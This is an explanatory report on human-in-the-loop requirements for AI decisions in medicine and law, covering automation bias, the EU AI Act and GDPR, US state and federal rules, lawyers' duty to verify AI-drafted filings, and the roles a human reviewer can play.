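# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decisions in medicine, law and security auditing

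## What is a human in the loop, and why do medicine and law rely on one?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an individual decision that an AI system also shapes, before the decision takes effect. Many laws and professional rules let doctors, hospitals, lawyers and courts use AI only if such a person checks its output. The idea is older than modern AI. Since about 1950, psychologists and engineers have studied people who supervise automatic machinery, and much of what they learned in cockpits and chemical plants is relevant to a doctor reading a computer's diagnosis.

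Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, illustrated the idea in an interview with Michigan Law. A patient photographs a lesion on one arm, and an AI system diagnoses it as precancerous from the image. The decision has no human in the loop if no person reviews the diagnosis, but it does if the system only flags the lesion as possibly precancerous and a dermatologist confirms it.

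English hospitals use both arrangements with the same software. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whose family doctor suspects cancer. *The technologies*, by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, lists DERM's intended uses as an automated tool or with a health professional's "second read". Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways* describes a process in which patients whose lesions DERM classes as benign get a letter and leave the urgent cancer pathway, while a dermatologist reviews lesions classed as malignant or premalignant, so DERM's classification determines whether a case has a human in the loop.

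Whether a second read is needed also depends on the hospital and the patient. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and lets them move to autonomous use once they are confident in their own practice. For patients with black or brown skin, it recommends a second read throughout a three-year evidence period because they make up fewer of the cases so far. The NHS's South East region adopted DERM in October 2026. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) called this the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

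### In, on and over the loop

The standard legal treatment is *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price. It defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision that a person and an algorithm make together. A doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool fits the definition, as does a lawyer who changes the search settings of a document-sorting tool halfway through a search. The person need not be good at the job or have any real power over the outcome, so someone who signs everything unread still counts. The professors chose this broad definition because they wanted to study laws that put people into decisions without making sure those people can do anything useful.

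People can also be less directly involved. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish three positions and identify how each usually fails. The clinic in the table is invented.

| Position | What the person does | In a skin clinic | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Takes part in each decision before it takes effect | A dermatologist confirms each flagged lesion | Approval becomes a rubber stamp when cases pile up |
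| On the loop | Watches the running system and can step in | A manager follows the day's results and can stop the discharge letters | Attention fades, or alerts become too many to heed |
| Over the loop | Sets objectives and reviews overall results | A hospital board examines missed cancers every quarter | Harm to individual patients comes to light late |

Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading because its focus on one person and one decision obscures everyone else involved. With DERM, engineers chose the training images and the point at which a lesion counts as suspicious, and hospital managers decided to buy it. Officials decided which patients should get a second read, and hospital staff collect the data that will show whether it works. None of these people counts as a human in the loop under the definition, though each affects more patients than any single dermatologist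 does.

Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on how its task is defined. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to move the car to a floor, but it has one, the passenger, if the task includes choosing the floor. Lawyers have found the same ambiguity in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Crootof and colleagues relay Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's objection that the rule applies to the final decision, so software that ranked or filtered people earlier can escape it. A narrow definition of the loop also makes lawmakers more likely to regulate the reviewer, who is limited by the available time and tools.

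### Why these two professions want a person

Price told Michigan Law that the human in the loop is a "go-to fix". An algorithm may be wrong for a particular patient, biased, or unkind, and the usual response to each worry is to add a person. Medicine and law have more reason than most fields to do so.

Errors in medicine and law are serious and often irreversible. A missed melanoma can kill, and a wrong judgment can cost someone their liberty or their home, so it is better to catch an error before the decision takes effect than to try to remedy it afterwards. Cases in both fields also vary. Crootof and colleagues point out that people can bend a rule that fits a case badly, and can carry principles from one field to another, as a judge does when moving from a criminal trial to a competition case. They contrasted this with algorithms that fail when a task changes slightly, though the contrast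 has weakened since 2023 because general-purpose AI models cope with far more variety. A doctor may still know something that nobody entered into the system, such as a remark the patient made on the way out.

Licensing rules keep people in the loop even where no rule addresses AI. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so an AI system that recommends a prescription drug needs one of them to prescribe it. Courts likewise allow mostly licensed lawyers to represent clients, and those lawyers are responsible for what they file. Liability also gives developers a reason to keep a physician involved, apart from any concern for accuracy. If a physician adopts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, Crootof and colleagues expect the physician to be more likely than the developer to be held liable, though the law is unsettled. The maker of IDx-DR, one of the few systems that diagnose without a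 clinician, carries malpractice insurance because it has no physician to bear that liability.

Medicine and law also rely on people to give reasons for decisions. Patients need an explanation before they can consent to treatment, and litigants who lose are owed one. A person can be questioned about a decision, although psychologists dispute how far the answers are rationalisations. Teachers in Houston successfully argued in court that their employer denied them due process by evaluating them with a secret scoring algorithm, because they could not find out how it reached its scores. Crootof and colleagues conclude from such cases that a government agency makes a decision harder to challenge by adding a person to the process, whether or not the person improves the decision.

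### False alarms, misses and automation bias

A reviewer is there to catch the software's mistakes. These can be false positives, such as flagging a harmless mole as cancer, or false negatives, such as passing a melanoma as harmless.

Most of the cases a reviewer sees can be false positives even when the software is good, because the condition it looks for is rare. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. Of 1,000 such patients, 60 have cancer and 940 do not. If a tool flags all 60 and wrongly flags a fifth of the rest, the dermatologist receives 248 cases, and 188 of them, about three in four, are false alarms.

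False negatives pose a different problem. When DERM is used autonomously, the dermatologist sees only the lesions it flags, and so can correct false alarms but not missed cancers. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) describes an NHS evaluation of more than 33,500 patients, in which DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it cleared a lesion, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. These percentages depend on how common cancer is in each group of patients, so they do not settle who reads lesions better. A second reader who checked every lesion DERM cleared could catch the missed cancers, which would be about one in every 500 lesions checked.

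Reviewers can also introduce error through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A lawyer might ask an AI system for ten precedents, look up nine, find them all genuine, and file the tenth unread, though it does not exist. Price told Michigan Law that people come to defer to a machine that gives good answers over time. The nine genuine precedents gave the lawyer some reason to trust the system, but they were no substitute for checking the tenth, which would have taken a minute.

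The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision that a person accepts mainly because a machine produced it as in effect automated, not just careless. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but in practice frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove bias, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was often right. Researchers who measure automation bias therefore plant errors to see whether people still follow the machine when it is wrong.

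### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Industrial psychologists had an explanation for weak human checking decades before chatbots became a concern. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a plant designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

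Lisanne Bainbridge, then at University College London, cited vigilance experiments from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

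Judging the machine's decisions is harder still. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, so the operator cannot retrace its work in real time and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is also a poor standard for accepting or rejecting one.

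Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use, a loss now known as deskilling. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of early automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running those plants by hand, and that their successors would never learn them. Operators also need a sense of the plant's current state. Those who ran plants manually would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get it, whereas a supervisor called in during an emergency has to act on very little information. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they seldom need anyone to step in.

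Some of these problems apply to medicine and law more than others. The half-hour limit applies mostly to people on the loop, and perhaps to a second reader working through hundreds of correctly cleared lesions. It applies less to a dermatologist who opens flagged cases one after another, because each case gives them something new to assess. The fading of skill applies fully, as does the difficulty of judging a system that outperforms its judge, which grows as AI improves. Bainbridge also described a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

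Despite these problems, Bainbridge expected people to stay, partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset, because most of designers' remedies depend on the variability they try to suppress.

### The MABA-MABA trap

If people and machines have different strengths, the obvious plan is to give each the work it does best. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors drew up such a division in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces its eleven entries. People were better at improvising and exercising judgment, for example, and machines at repetitive work and at doing many things at once. The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for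 "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. They were right, since one entry gave people the advantage in perceiving patterns of light, which is the work DERM now does.

The "MABA-MABA trap" is Crootof and colleagues' name for a mistake lawmakers make with this kind of reasoning. A lawmaker notices that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly, knows that people handle them better, and requires a person in the loop, expecting the best of both. Everyday definitions include the same expectation. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an approach that "combines the strengths of both humans and machines".

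The lawmaker leaves out how the person and the machine behave once they work together. Dekker and Woods (2002) had already objected in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The person may then lose the strengths that justified adding them. For instance, a dermatologist who sees only the lesions that software has flagged gets less practice with ordinary ones.

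Self-driving cars show the danger of handing control to a human when software struggles. The software follows a lane well but copes badly with strange debris on the road, where people can improvise. However, a driver who has not been steering cannot take in the scene and react in an instant. American safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched off less than one second before impact. Crootof and colleagues note that such a handover does little for safety and much to shift the blame to the driver.

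IBM sold Watson for Oncology as a tool for recommending cancer treatments, but some of its recommendations were unsafe. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. In law, Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who asked participants to make decisions from pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in them, as participants absorbed the algorithm's pattern instead of correcting it.

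De Winter and Dodou defend the list as an explanation of what gets automated. They argue that it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that work goes to machines once machines do it better. They don't defend it as a guide for engineers, so the objection to basing legislation on it stands. The trap also doesn't imply that pairing people with machines always works badly. In chess, teams of people and computers for a time beat both people and computers playing alone. The mistake is to assume such a result and write it into law.

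Lawmakers keep requiring a human in the loop because a named reviewer is easy to regulate and shows the public that somebody has acted. But the requirement can cancel the benefit of the technology. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work doesn't help a town that has no ophthalmologist if an ophthalmologist must double-check every answer. Where a reviewer is available, Price wants the rule to state the reviewer's role, since checking a result for accuracy and explaining it kindly to a patient are different jobs. Crootof and colleagues count nine such roles.

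## What do current rules require the human to do?

Rules on AI in medicine and law usually name a person who must be involved, such as a physician or the lawyer who signs a court filing. They differ much more in what that person must do. Some of the most demanding rules are not yet in force. The European Union has postponed its main rule on human oversight until at least December 2027, and Utah's definition of a meaningful review is only a draft.

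### The European Union's general rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats some uses as high-risk, including AI in many medical devices and AI that helps judges research and interpret the law. Its Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops such a system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

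- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

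Neither article requires a person to approve each output. A hospital could comply by putting someone on the loop, if that suited the risk. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

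The article is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual does so. People who know about a bias can still show it, and the article sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output.

These duties do not apply yet. The first were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the administration of justice. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended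 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, and they face less risk if an individual doesn't understand AI well enough, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

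The GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018 and binds organisations that use personal data to make decisions about people. Article 22, quoted in full in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The human may therefore become involved after the decision, and only on request, so they would not be a human in the loop as the first section defined it. Even under these exceptions, an organisation may use health data only with explicit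 consent or for a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards.

The 2023 case was about whether a company could avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

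The German court that referred the case was concerned that, under this argument, SCHUFA would owe OQ no further explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court of Justice shared this concern. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that it observed that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

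That ruling partly meets Binns and Veale's objection that software can escape the rule by ranking people before the final decision. A score falls under Article 22 if the later decision depends heavily on it, even if a bank employee reviews each refusal but approves nearly all of them. The case concerned credit, but a hospital's risk score might also count as a decision if doctors almost always followed it. European data protection authorities had already said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

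The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, described them as weakening the article and reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped them. The wider package of GDPR amendments was still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case, so the original article still applied.

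### American rules for doctors and insurers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, but a 2016 statute exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a health professional about a particular patient. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. DERM analyses images, so it could not qualify even if it gave a clear basis for its recommendations.

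This test applies to software makers and concerns what a product allows clinicians to do. Suppose a program recommends stopping a drug and shows the kidney results and the guideline behind its advice, so a doctor can check them against the patient's record. The program keeps its exemption even if the doctor clicks past this information, because the test depends on the product's intended use and nobody has to show that users review anything.

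The FDA explains how it applies the test in guidance, which does not bind companies as the statute does. Since 2022, it has treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, because a clinician with minutes to act cannot realistically review the basis of the advice. In 2022 the FDA also expected software to offer a choice of options. Under its January 2026 guidance, it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test. The explanation is now a more important check, because a clinician may receive one answer, with no alternatives to compare it with, from a product the FDA has not examined.

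Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI when they review whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law requires this reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, but sets no minimum review time. It also bars the software from relying solely on data about groups of patients.

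A second California law, AB 1979, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent professional judgment when decision support informs care, as the physician Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The law also forbids AI from performing, on its own, functions reserved for licensed professionals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2026. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so facilities will probably have to comply from January 2027.

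AB 1979 leaves open which steps are reasonable. A hospital might give doctors a button to reject the software's advice but schedule so many patients that they rarely have time to use it. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override such software. He also vetoed SB 903, which would have required a licensed professional to interpret the result of a mental health questionnaire scored by AI. In his veto message, he objected to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including a requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations.

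Maine prohibits some uses of AI instead of requiring human review. A law of April 2026, HB 2082, lets licensed mental health professionals use AI only for administration and limited supplementary tasks (Holland & Knight, 2026). They may not use it to make treatment decisions or for therapeutic communication, or let it interact independently with patients. A therapist who carefully checked an AI system's treatment decision before adopting it would still risk breaking this law, whereas many other rules would treat that check as the safeguard.

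### Utah's definition of a meaningful review

Among these medical rules, Utah's draft describes review most exactly. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted the draft on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's terms.

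The draft divides clinical AI into three classes, according to how far the software can go before a clinician steps in:

- *Assistive* software offers help such as draft notes or a possible diagnosis. A licensed provider must make an "affirmative decision" before any clinical action follows.
- *Directive* software acts first, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. It has to follow a written protocol that the draft requires to be approved.
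- *Integrated autonomous* software makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review at all.

The same product can fall into two classes depending on how it is used. DERM would probably be assistive in a clinic where a dermatologist confirms every result before the patient receives it, but it would be integrated autonomous where it discharges patients on its own.

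Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and to have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review. The examples below are set in a hypothetical skin clinic that uses AI to diagnose lesions.

| Practice that does not count as meaningful review | Example in a skin clinic |
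|---|---|
| Checking only a sample of outputs | A dermatologist reads one result in ten |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A dermatologist reads each result the day after the patient's letter goes out |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | A nurse checks that every lesion has a result |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | Letters go out at five o'clock unless a dermatologist objects |
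| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge the one at hand | A dermatologist approves hundreds of results in an hour without seeing the photographs |

The fourth exclusion matters because a clinician's silence is ambiguous. If nobody objects to a letter by five o'clock, a dermatologist may have agreed with the result or may have been on another ward. An affirmative decision shows that somebody acted, but not that they looked carefully. The fifth exclusion addresses part of that problem by not counting work as review if nobody could do it properly. It will be the hardest to enforce. Records show when a letter was sent, but regulators would have to judge how many cases are too many for a given doctor and task.

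The draft would allow AI that works without meaningful review, but it would confine directive and integrated autonomous systems to regulatory mitigation agreements, the temporary contracts through which Utah lets companies test AI under state supervision. Under the *Utah Code*, such an agreement can permit a technology despite a law that might impede it, and can set reporting requirements and safeguards.

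One of these agreements covers a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that about 10% of prescriptions go to a random safety check. Out of 1,000 renewals in one class, a person would check the first 250 and about 75 of the rest, and nobody would check the other 675 or so. The random checks can reveal a pattern of errors but do not protect each patient, and under the draft they would not count as meaningful review.

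In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, in areas including drug management and women's health. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these could eventually lead to AI providing care plans and medications without human review. Utah is therefore defining review strictly while also testing care without it, and the draft would keep a clear legal distinction between reviewed and unreviewed care.

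The draft would also require hospitals to keep a written record of six things about every AI tool they run: its version, its class, the patients it serves, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures, and who is responsible for legal claims. Hospitals could not require anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment, and the state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence. The draft's liability provisions include a ban on agreements that waive malpractice liability.

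A federal rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 28 December. Nonalgorithmic reports that certified health record systems will then no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs. Utah's draft, by contrast, would have hospitals obtain that information before they deploy a tool. A doctor who doesn't know that half of a tool's warnings are false alarms, for example, has to guess how far to trust the next one.

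### Licences for AI that acts without review

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that would let states license companies to provide care through AI. The bill distinguishes four roles for AI. Informational AI supplies information without suggesting an action, and advisory AI suggests options to a clinician or patient. Supervised autonomous AI can carry out a treatment plan while a licensed provider "retains intervening ability". Fully autonomous AI can diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision "for each distinct case", even for critical conditions if the company has the right licence.

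The word "supervised" would allow much less review under the model act than under Utah's draft. A provider who can intervene but does not have to approve anything is "on the loop", and Utah's draft expressly excludes arrangements in which the output proceeds unless a clinician stops it. Under the model act, a company could describe its system as supervised even if no doctor had looked at a particular patient's case.

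The model act places a lighter duty on the recipient of AI advice than did an earlier bill in the Iowa Legislature that was based on it. Under the bill, the recipient was expected to "review, contextualize, and determine" whether and how to act on advisory output at each patient encounter. The institute's August 2026 version of the act still treats such output as no substitute for clinical judgment, but the recipient is expected only to determine how to proceed.

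The institute argues that shortages of doctors and long waits already harm patients, so delaying autonomous AI does harm too. This argument is stronger where patients would otherwise have no doctor, as in Price's example of the town without an ophthalmologist, than in a hospital where a doctor is available to check. The act preserves a patient's right to human review and requires a physician, the medical director, to oversee the service's scope, safety protocols and rules for escalating cases. The medical director works over the loop and need not see individual decisions.

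Critics object to how easily a company could get the licence. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new service would receive a provisional licence for two years, then graduate if it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state failed to decide on the application within 90 days, the provisional licence would be issued automatically on the basis of the company's sworn attestation. An AI system could then treat patients without any official having approved it or anyone reviewing its individual decisions. A rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do would need two-thirds support on an advisory board appointed by the governor.

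No bill to adopt the act has passed so far. Versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the institute posted a revised version on 25 September. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* is a draft of the same proposal that a member submitted to ALEC, an association that circulates model bills among state legislators. Such drafts become ALEC policy only after its members and board approve them.

The American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, accepts that AI may take on some clinical functions but opposes licensing it as a physician. Its October 2026 framework, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, defines a licence for AI as permission to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". The framework would make an AI's clinical authority depend on evidence and continued good performance.

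Both proposals could permit some work without review of each case. Under the AMA's proposal, a state would authorise a function, such as renewing one type of prescription, while the Cicero Institute's model act would create a new kind of healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic considers the model act worse for patients because a state can question and discipline a licensed physician, but the act's licence would bind a company while software made the decision. In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

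### What lawyers must verify

Lawyers' duties apply to the documents they submit, whatever tools they used to write them. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which has required a reasonable inquiry since 1983, binds lawyers and people who represent themselves in federal civil cases. By signing a filing, they certify that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that they believe its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to once they investigate further.

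The rule does not mention AI, but it still applies when AI is used. Someone who files a citation that an AI system fabricated, without looking it up, has certified an argument without making the required inquiry. The inquiry must come before filing, and how thorough it must be depends on the circumstances. A lawyer with a deadline that night may have less time to research an argument, but checking whether a cited case exists takes minutes.

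The American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion is advisory because state courts and bars write the binding rules, but those rules mostly follow the ABA's model. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's abilities and limits and verify its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. For work submitted to a court, they must check the output, including its citations, and correct any errors.

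Opinion 512 accepts sampling for some other work. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not necessarily read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Utah's draft would not accept the same method as meaningful review of a diagnosis. A law firm may tolerate an occasional weak summary in a thousand contracts, but each wrong diagnosis reaches a patient.

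UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules in late May 2026 to explicitly require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The library suspects the court made the change because of the burden on court staff, who otherwise have to find fabricated citations themselves.

A judge's assistant can check in a database whether a case exists. The same library distinguishes plain fabrications from subtler errors, in which a filing cites a real case but misstates what it decided. Somebody has to read the case to find those errors. Citation-checking software can therefore help with the first part of the Florida duty, but a lawyer who confirms only that every case is real may still mislead the court.

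### Which rules test the quality of review?

| Rule or proposal | Who must comply | What it demands of human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Competent overseers with the means to override or stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people | Human intervention on request where a contract or consent permits automation | In force |
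| FDA exemption | Makers of decision support | A clinician must be able to review the basis of the advice | In force |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | A licensed professional considers the patient's own circumstances | In force |
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities | Reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgment | Signed, due in January 2027 |
| Utah draft | Health facilities and AI companies | Review of each output, with enough time, information and authority | Draft |
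| Cicero model act | Companies that provide care through AI | No review of each case for fully autonomous AI | Model bill |
| Rule 11 | Lawyers and litigants in federal civil cases | Reasonable inquiry before filing | In force |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Lawyers, as guidance | Checking that suits the tool and the task | Advisory |
| Florida rule | People who file in Florida courts | Confirmation that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted in May 2026 |

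No rule in the table can be met quite as easily as the broad definition of a human in the loop, which requires only that a person be present. The older licensing law from the first section comes closest, since it requires a licensed prescriber's signature on a prescription, however little thought the prescriber gave it. AB 1979 requires more on paper, but a facility might meet it with a policy that leaves the final decision to doctors. The FDA exemption ensures that a clinician has something to review but doesn't require anyone to review it.

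The AI Act and Utah's draft regulate the conditions for good review. Both require a person with the authority to reject the output. Only Utah's draft requires review before the output reaches the patient and disqualifies any individual review if the reviewer's workload is excessive. The AI Act requires overseers to have "the necessary support", which could include enough time, but it gives hospitals more freedom to decide what that means.

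SB 1120 and the lawyers' rules come closer to testing whether the person did the review. An insurer's physician who denies care without opening the patient's record has not met SB 1120's requirements, even if the denial is medically correct. Lawyers' reviews are the easiest to test afterwards because the filing is public and the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. No opposing lawyer checks a patient's diagnosis, and the patient may not learn of an error for years.

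None of these rules requires anyone to measure what share of an AI system's errors a reviewer catches. A hospital could give its doctors training, time and full authority, as Utah proposes, and still not know whether they catch one wrong diagnosis in ten or nine in ten. The Cicero model act includes a performance standard, but it applies to the AI, which must match a reasonably prudent human provider.

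## What roles can the human play, and what does each role need?

Nobody can measure a reviewer's performance until someone defines the reviewer's job, and lawmakers rarely do. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, several of which have nothing to do with better decisions. Most of the examples in the table are invented.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In medicine | In law |
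|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the decision | A dermatologist rejects a false cancer alarm | A lawyer deletes a fabricated citation |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | A nurse sets a drip by hand when the pump's software crashes | A clerk halts software that is sending out wrong summonses |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A surgeon explains why a scan calls for an operation | A judge explains a sentence |
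| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A doctor discusses end-of-life care face to face | A parole board hears a prisoner in person |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A physician signs a prescription | A lawyer signs a court filing |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | A hospital names an "AI reviewer" to satisfy inspectors | A court assigns an official to "oversee" a risk score |
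| Friction | Slow the system down | A pharmacist approves each automated refill | A magistrate approves each automated surveillance request |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A radiologist keeps reading scans that software reads as well | A lawyer keeps drafting wills that software could draft |
| Interface | Connect people with the software | A doctor turns a patient's description into medical terms for the software | A paralegal enters a client's facts and explains the result |

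One person often has several roles. For example, a doctor who signs a prescription that software proposed may be there to correct any errors, explain the prescription to the patient and take responsibility for it.

### What the main roles need

A human in the corrective role can make three kinds of correction. Error correction means catching output that is false. Situational correction means changing output that suits most people but not the person in question. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which would be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A judge makes the same kind of correction when adjusting a sentence for a mitigating fact that the sentencing guidelines leave out. Bias correction means countering errors that affect one group more than others, as when facial recognition misidentifies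 Black women more often than White men.

Reviewers need different information to correct errors, make situational corrections and correct bias. To correct an error, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the software, and the skill and time to assess it. Situational correction depends on knowing the patient or defendant. Correcting bias requires results from many cases, because bias is hard to see in one. For example, a dermatologist who checks a single lesion cannot tell that the software misses more melanomas on dark skin. For all three kinds of correction, the reviewer also needs the authority to change the result and a motive to use it.

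A person in a resilience role needs a working way to stop the system, current information about what it is doing, and practice at doing the work by hand. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but does not need the power to change them. Without that understanding, the explanation is a rationalisation, though it may still persuade people. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people thought a legal decision less legitimate the more AI contributed to it, although how the data was gathered mattered far more. Adding a person might therefore make a decision look more legitimate without improving it.

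What a dignitary role needs depends on why a human decision is more respectful than an automated one. If it is enough that a person made the decision, that person needs no special information. If the point is to give people a hearing, the decision-maker needs time to listen and authority to act on what they learn.

It is fair to hold a person accountable only if they have, in Crootof and colleagues' words, "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A person in a friction role needs permission to be slow. A person in an interface role needs to communicate well with both the public and the software, but may need no authority. People in stand-in or warm-body roles only have to be present.

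### Four conditions for effective oversight

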